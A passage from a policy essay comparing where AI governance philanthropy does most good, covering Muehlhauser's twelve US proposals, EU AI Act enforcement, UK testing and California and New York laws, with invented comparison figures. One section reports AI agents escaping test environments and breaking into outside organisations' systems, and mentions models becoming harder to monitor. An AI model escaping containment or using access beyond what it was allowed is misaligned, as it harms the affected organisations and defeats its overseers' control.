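| 2. Security features on chips | Voluntary only | Nvidia's location checks for some foreign customers, November 2026; Chip Security Act pending |
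| 3. Tracking chips and licensing large clusters | Adopted, then reversed | Cluster reporting under Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025; no domestic licence |
| 4. Tracking and licensing frontier models | Adopted, then reversed | Model reporting under the same order; no licence |
| 5. Information security requirements | Voluntary only | Companies' commitments, July 2023 |
| 6. Safety tests and independent audits | Voluntary only | CAISI evaluations since 2024; accord, September 2026 |
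| 7. Money for safety and evaluation research | Adopted | Funding for the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, from 2024 |
| 8. Money for defensive information security | Adopted | The Pentagon's AI Cyber Challenge, August 2023 |
| 9. Antitrust protection for safety collaboration | Not adopted | None |
| 10. Incident reporting | Not adopted | AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026, and FRONTIER Act, July 2026, both pending |
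| 11. Clearer liability | Not adopted | None |
| 12. Rapid shutdown of clusters | Not adopted | None |

Of the twelve ideas, two were adopted, three were adopted and then reversed, three became voluntary and four were not adopted. Some of these ratings are generous. Ideas 3 and 4 each combined tracking with a licence, and the government only did the tracking, so a stricter count would put both under not adopted. The two ideas marked as adopted cost companies nothing, and the government would probably have spent something on both even without a list of proposals. In the other direction, the November 2026 rule does license some large clusters abroad, and part of idea 2 will become law if the defence bill passes with the Chip Security Act in it.

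The United States also still has time to adopt the ideas on the list. Soon after the list appeared, a reader set up a betting market on whether the country would adopt each one by 2028, and those bets have at least another year to run.

Nearly every binding federal measure on AI since Muehlhauser published his list has concerned exports of chips and chipmaking machines. He had left export controls off the list because they already existed and he saw both advantages and drawbacks in them. These measures restrict what China can buy but don't limit what American developers can train.

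He wrote that being able to slow AI down in a future dangerous period was more important than slowing it in 2023, and most of the twelve ideas would have given the government some way to slow it. In September 2026, the heads of leading companies called for a slower pace, but the government required no licence that it could withhold and had no tested way to shut down a training run. Clayton rejected a pause, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as KUNR reported. An agreement among rivals to slow down might break antitrust law, which is the problem idea 9 was meant to solve.

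### Did the people and the analysis outlast the reversals?

The clearest remnant of the order is its threshold of 10^26 operations. The reporting duty that used it ended in January 2025, but the diffusion rule's control on model weights used the same figure, as did the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 and Fiefia in Utah. Once officials have settled on a definition, later drafters can copy it without repeating the argument, so some of the work behind the order remained useful after the order was gone. But training that only a few companies could afford in 2023 becomes cheaper every year, so the same threshold now covers more of them.

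People have also stayed in AI policy, often by changing employers. Saif Khan studied the chip supply chain at CSET, worked on export controls in the Biden administration and then joined the Institute for Progress, the think tank that Watney co-founded. In 2026 he was a lead author of *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which draws on CSET's research and asks Congress to legislate on incident reporting and on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. Fist, Khan and their colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they argue that the government won't be able to do it well unless it prepares now. This is close to what Muehlhauser hoped for in 2021, when he suggested building up credible experts before anyone knew which policies to ask for.

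Export controls needed such people most. Muehlhauser had predicted that the controls would need "ongoing maintenance by technically sophisticated policymakers", and the H800 and the rented data centres both proved him right. But expertise in the responsible agency isn't enough if its leaders don't want to act. When the Commerce Department finally restricted remote access, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of a split within the government.

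It's harder to show that any of this changed the outcome in 2026. The case for restricting chip sales changed little between December 2025, when Nvidia won, and December 2026, when it was losing. In between, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, and returned 11 days later. Voters also gave the other party control of Congress. Those events made lawmakers willing to act, and analysts had little to do with either.

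Analysts and staff were able to prepare bills in advance. The three chip measures had been in Congress for months before Huang resigned, and they went into the defence package with few changes. This is what Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict, and it's the best evidence that preparation helped. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's money was necessary, because Banks and other critics of China had their own reasons to write such bills. The FRONTIER Act is a better test of whether the money was needed, since it deals with catastrophic risks that the funder cared about and few others were paying anyone to study in 2019. When the old Congress entered its last weeks, one author was rewriting that bill and another hadn't agreed to the changes.

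## Would the same money have done more in Brussels, London or the US states?

By December 2026 the EU, California and New York had all passed laws that put duties on frontier AI companies, while Congress was still arguing over the FRONTIER Act. Britain had no such law, but its government had set up a well-funded institute to test models. Open Philanthropy is recorded as giving only $1.1 million to organisations based in the EU after 2022, and none of its thirteen largest recipients had state law as its stated subject. The progress elsewhere doesn't show that choosing Washington was a mistake, because the other governments made it with little of the funder's money and may not have needed more. A fair comparison depends on what an extra grant would have changed in each place.

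### What the EU requires of frontier companies

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Companies have more duties if their model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as GPT-4's probably did. The threshold in President Biden's order was ten times higher.

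A company whose AI model poses systemic risks must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the risks as large-scale harms involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over AI. Apart from threats to fundamental rights, these are close to the risks that Open Philanthropy set up its programme to address.

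The act doesn't specify how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do before a model reaches them. It then sends the Commission a report on each model. The company also has two days to make a first incident report if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

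According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act, but they have to find their own way to show that they comply.

Under these rules, a company can release a model without waiting for approval, and the Commission steps in afterwards if it thinks the company has broken them.

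### How far the Commission has used its powers

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Since then it has been able to demand information, access models to test them, and order companies to reduce risks or withdraw models from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private talks with companies as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers added only if needed. The Commission soon found that talks weren't enough. Its AI Office, which supervises these companies, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First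 Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's is probably better because his firm represents model providers.

One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training content and hadn't joined the talks. The other went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

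The first hard case came from two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts the original Euronews report.

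The act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters that this puts the tests out of the Commission's reach, while Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open. The Commission may have an answer in OpenAI's case. One of the two models involved was Sol, the company's flagship at the time, and if Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had to manage its risks even while testing it.

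In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three European nonprofits wrote to the EU's heads of government urging the Commission to go further, up to fines and removal from the market, which suggests it had taken neither step.

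The AI Office's small staff is one reason for caution. Of its 140 people, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Sixty outside experts also advise the office, and they held a special meeting on the incidents in October. The rules for compulsory model testing are also very new. The regulation on how a company must provide access came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

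### Britain has an institute but no law

The British government took the opposite route. It held the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. It also turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The EU's code and California's SB 53 later included provisions for similar frameworks, so Britain's voluntary approach may have prepared the way for binding rules elsewhere.

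The institute tests models that companies choose to give it. Shortly before the Seoul summit, it published results for five unnamed models, all of which gave harmful answers after simple attempts to bypass their safeguards. Later in 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. No British law requires a company to give the institute a model, wait for its results or fix the problems it finds.

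Before winning the election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later Britain still had no frontier AI law. It may still have been easier to get one in London than in Washington. A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons doesn't need opposition votes, so a campaign could in principle succeed by persuading a handful of ministers. But those ministers were also courting investment from AI companies, which a funder can't do much about.

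### What the states passed

California came closest to the rules Muehlhauser had wanted from Congress. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and yearly audits by outsiders. They would also have had to report safety incidents, and the state could have sued them over severe harm. The bill included, in some form, five of his twelve ideas (information security, testing and audits, incident reporting, liability and shutdown).

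Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a rule based on size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, over which the EU's power is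 much less certain.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since taken up frontier AI too, in SB 315.

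| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties on frontier companies | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, secure models, report incidents | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | Running since 2023 | None; access is voluntary | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, audits, shutdown, incident reports | None |
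| California SB 53 | Applies since January 2026 | Publish a framework, report incidents and internal risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines in the last two rows are tiny for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The state laws so depend mostly on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid a lawsuit, whereas the Commission could in theory take a product off a market of 450 million people. The fight in Congress over pre-emption also puts all the state rules at risk, but not the EU's.

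### Did Open Philanthropy's grantees help?

Open Philanthropy's money did reach Brussels, mostly through British organisations. Two of the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice came from organisations it funds. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the working group on how companies govern risk, and Marta Ziosi of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative was a vice-chair of the group on identifying and assessing risk. Anderljung, who co-wrote GovAI's 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect, now also sits on the European Commission's Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts.

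Counting grants by address therefore understates what Open Philanthropy did for Europe, since some of GovAI's money paid for people who knew enough about frontier models to help write EU rules. But the act already required a code, and the Commission picked the chairs from a large field. The code would still have existed with different vice-chairs, perhaps with weaker or vaguer wording.

The two EU-based grantees, Talos and Training for Good, train people for policy jobs. They would influence policy, if at all, through trainees who go on to work at the AI Office or advise members of the European Parliament. This is slower and less certain than paying fellows to work inside government offices, as the Horizon Institute does in Washington. In Brussels, a funder would mostly have to train candidates and hope the Commission hired them.

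In Britain, Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI, became the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised the government on extreme risks, but its $5.1 million from Open Philanthropy arrived nine months after the Bletchley summit, too late to have helped bring it about. The AI Security Institute's money came from the Treasury. Ministers promised the taskforce that became the institute £100 million, about $125 million at the time, which is more than Open Philanthropy's recorded AI governance grants to all countries combined from 2023 to mid-2025.

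The link is even weaker in California. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm was one of SB 1047's three sponsors. None of SB 53's three sponsors is among Open Philanthropy's recorded recipients. Berger and Oehlsen praised SB 53 in 2025, but their praise doesn't show that Open Philanthropy funded work on it.

### Why a good result doesn't show that a grant would have helped

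The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most philanthropists had taken an interest in it. If the EU was going to regulate frontier models regardless of philanthropic funding, another $5 million for Brussels think tanks would only have paid for commentary on the law.

Parts of the law were less secure than that. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules on general-purpose models with self-regulation, and negotiators settled the matter only in the last weeks. A well-prepared advocate might have made a difference then, but the Future of Life Institute had already been pressing the EU to cover general-purpose models since 2021, with money that didn't come from Open Philanthropy. The rules survived, but that doesn't show whether funding another group would have added anything.

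A place can also use only so much money. Suppose that four small groups in Brussels each spend $1 million a year on frontier AI (an invented figure). The four-to-one split between Washington and Brussels discussed earlier would give Brussels about $6 million more a year. If the groups shared this equally, each one's budget would rise to about $2.5 million. They would have to hire people who understand both machine learning and EU procedure, and the AI Office and the companies want the same people. In Washington, Open Philanthropy had spent years and more than $100 million increasing the supply of people with comparable skills.

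Open Philanthropy could have started earlier in Brussels. The shortage of organisations there in 2023 partly resulted from funders' earlier decisions, so it is a better justification for the 2023 grants than for the 2026 grants.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this table are invented. They compare a grant of the same size in each city.

| City | Rise in the chance of a rule | Share of frontier development covered | Chance that the rule lasts | Result |
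|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1 point | 90% | 30% | 0.27 points |
| Brussels | 2 points | 60% | 80% | 0.96 points |

Multiplying the three figures together shows how much the grant raises the expected share of frontier development under a lasting rule. For Washington that is 1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 percentage points, and for Brussels it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. On these numbers, the grant would achieve about three and a half times as much in Brussels, even though an American rule would cover 50% more frontier development.

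Brussels stays ahead even if any one input changes a lot. The two cities would be level if coverage in Brussels fell from 60% to about 17%, because 2 × 0.17 × 0.8 is about 0.27. If a federal rule were certain to last, Washington would rise to 0.90 and still be slightly behind. If groups in Brussels had half as much influence because their funder was American, as Coefficient Giving suggested to donors in 2025, Brussels would fall to 0.48 and still be ahead.

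Brussels is more likely to lose the comparison with Washington as funding grows. If the good organisations in Brussels already have what they need, each further grant there might raise the chance of a rule by half as much as the one before. The second grant would then be worth 0.48 points and the third 0.24, which is less than the first grant in Washington. On these numbers, a funder should make two grants in Brussels before making any in Washington. This supports giving Brussels a substantial share of the money, which it didn't get, but not moving the whole programme there.

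The comparison also assumes that all rules are equally useful. A federal licence that let officials stop a dangerous training run might be worth far more than a European duty to write a risk report. If it were worth more than about 3.6 times as much, Washington would be the better choice. The comparison can also include Muehlhauser's old worry that a successful campaign might do harm. If there is a one in four chance that the European rule does as much harm as it would otherwise do good, the value for Brussels halves to 0.48. If the chance is a little over one in three, the value falls below Washington's, assuming that the American rule is sure to do good.

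The same formula works for a state. A grant in Sacramento that raised the chance of a rule by three percentage points, with 80% coverage and a 30% chance of surviving Congress, would be worth 0.72. London doesn't fit the formula well because it mainly produces test results, not rules, and the value of those results depends on whether companies and other governments act on them.

### Which inputs nobody knows

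Nobody has measured the values in the table's first column for any city. That would require comparing similar bills that had different amounts of philanthropic support, and there are too few frontier AI bills to do so. The grantees' own claims don't help much, as the dispute over CAIP's record shows. The table gives Brussels a two-to-one advantage based on a guess that a government already writing rules is easier to influence than one that isn't. Such a government could just as easily be harder to influence, if it has already made up its mind and listens less.

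Coverage is partly a legal question, and it varies too much by risk for a single percentage to describe. The AI Act covers nearly every frontier company when the risk comes from a chatbot on sale in Paris, but it may cover none of them when an agent escapes during a test before release. The comparison therefore depends on which risks a funder cares about. Someone who mainly fears misuse of released models should put European coverage far above the 17% at which the two cities come out equal, while someone who fears accidents inside the companies might put it below. Both positions are reasonable until the question is resolved, which the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could do.

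There is little evidence on whether rules last. Biden's reporting duty and diffusion rule didn't, but both were executive measures, so a 30% chance of lasting may be too low for the kind of statute Muehlhauser wanted. If both rows used 80%, Washington would score 0.72 against 0.96, close enough that their order would depend on the other guesses.

The EU's 80% might be too high. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone some duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027, though it kept the duties for frontier models. The Commission may also leave its powers under the act unused if it fears American tariffs. Soares reports that when Brussels announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The value of a grant in Brussels therefore depends partly on who is in power in Washington.

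What a grant could affect in Brussels has also changed over time. In 2023 it might have affected the text of the act, and in 2024 and 2025 the code. Both have been in place since August 2026, but it is uncertain whether the Commission will use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that wants early enforcement, told Soares that "the first three to six months" would probably set the tone for years. If she's right, money for people who can check companies' claims, or press the Commission to check them, is most useful before February 2027. The letter to the EU's leaders called for public capacity to verify what companies report about themselves, and outside researchers funded by a foundation could supply some of it.

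### What the funder changed in 2026

Coefficient Giving has partly separated the two kinds of work. In July 2026 Watney, its first managing director of public policy, took over US AI policy, along with a fund for economic growth and the organisation's government relations. Muehlhauser's team kept international policy. Coefficient Giving expected the team to keep making some American grants for a while but hoped Watney would eventually take over all of them.

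A team focused mainly on international policy could help Brussels and London, because it has less reason to put grants there last. For years, possible grants in both places competed with Washington work for the attention of the same few people. One of the team's members, Ed Williams, joined in May 2026 from the British civil service, where he had worked on data centres, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams*.

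Washington still got more of the new posts. Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* describes a senior adviser on US policy who joined from a congressman's office in March. *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertised for several grantmakers to work in person at Coefficient Giving's Washington office, who could build support for AI governance across both parties that "survives changes in power". That wording fits the revocation of Biden's order, and the hiring amounts to an attempt to raise the 30% in the table.

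Another advert from the same year, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, listed posts on the governance team for generalists, specialists in US policy, a specialist in China and one in information security, but none for a specialist in the EU. The China specialist was to support Chinese work on AI safety and cooperation with the West, which shows that the team was willing to hire for one foreign country when it thought the case was strong.

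According to the same advert, the governance team moved over $140 million in 2025. That is nearly twice the $78.1 million in published grants from January 2023 to June 2025. Some of the difference may come from technical work on security, money from other donors or grants made after June. Even so, a large part of the programme's recent giving doesn't appear in the public lists, and Europe's share of it could be quite different from 1.4%.

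The staff shortage had also continued. According to the advert, the "biggest constraint" is "people, not funding", and each grantmaker on the catastrophic-risk teams handles more than $10 million a year on average. Even so, hiring one person to look for grants in Brussels would be a cheap way to find out whether the next hire should focus there too.

The end of the open call makes such a person more important. When *Request for Proposals* closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it wanted its staff to spend more time finding critical gaps and filling them itself. It expected to hold more calls but didn't say when. An open call helps in places a funder doesn't know well, because a group in Brussels or Sacramento can put itself forward. Staff who search for gaps themselves can start an organisation where none exists, which would deal with the shortage of good European groups. But they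 will look first in the places they already know, and in 2026 most of the new jobs were in Washington.
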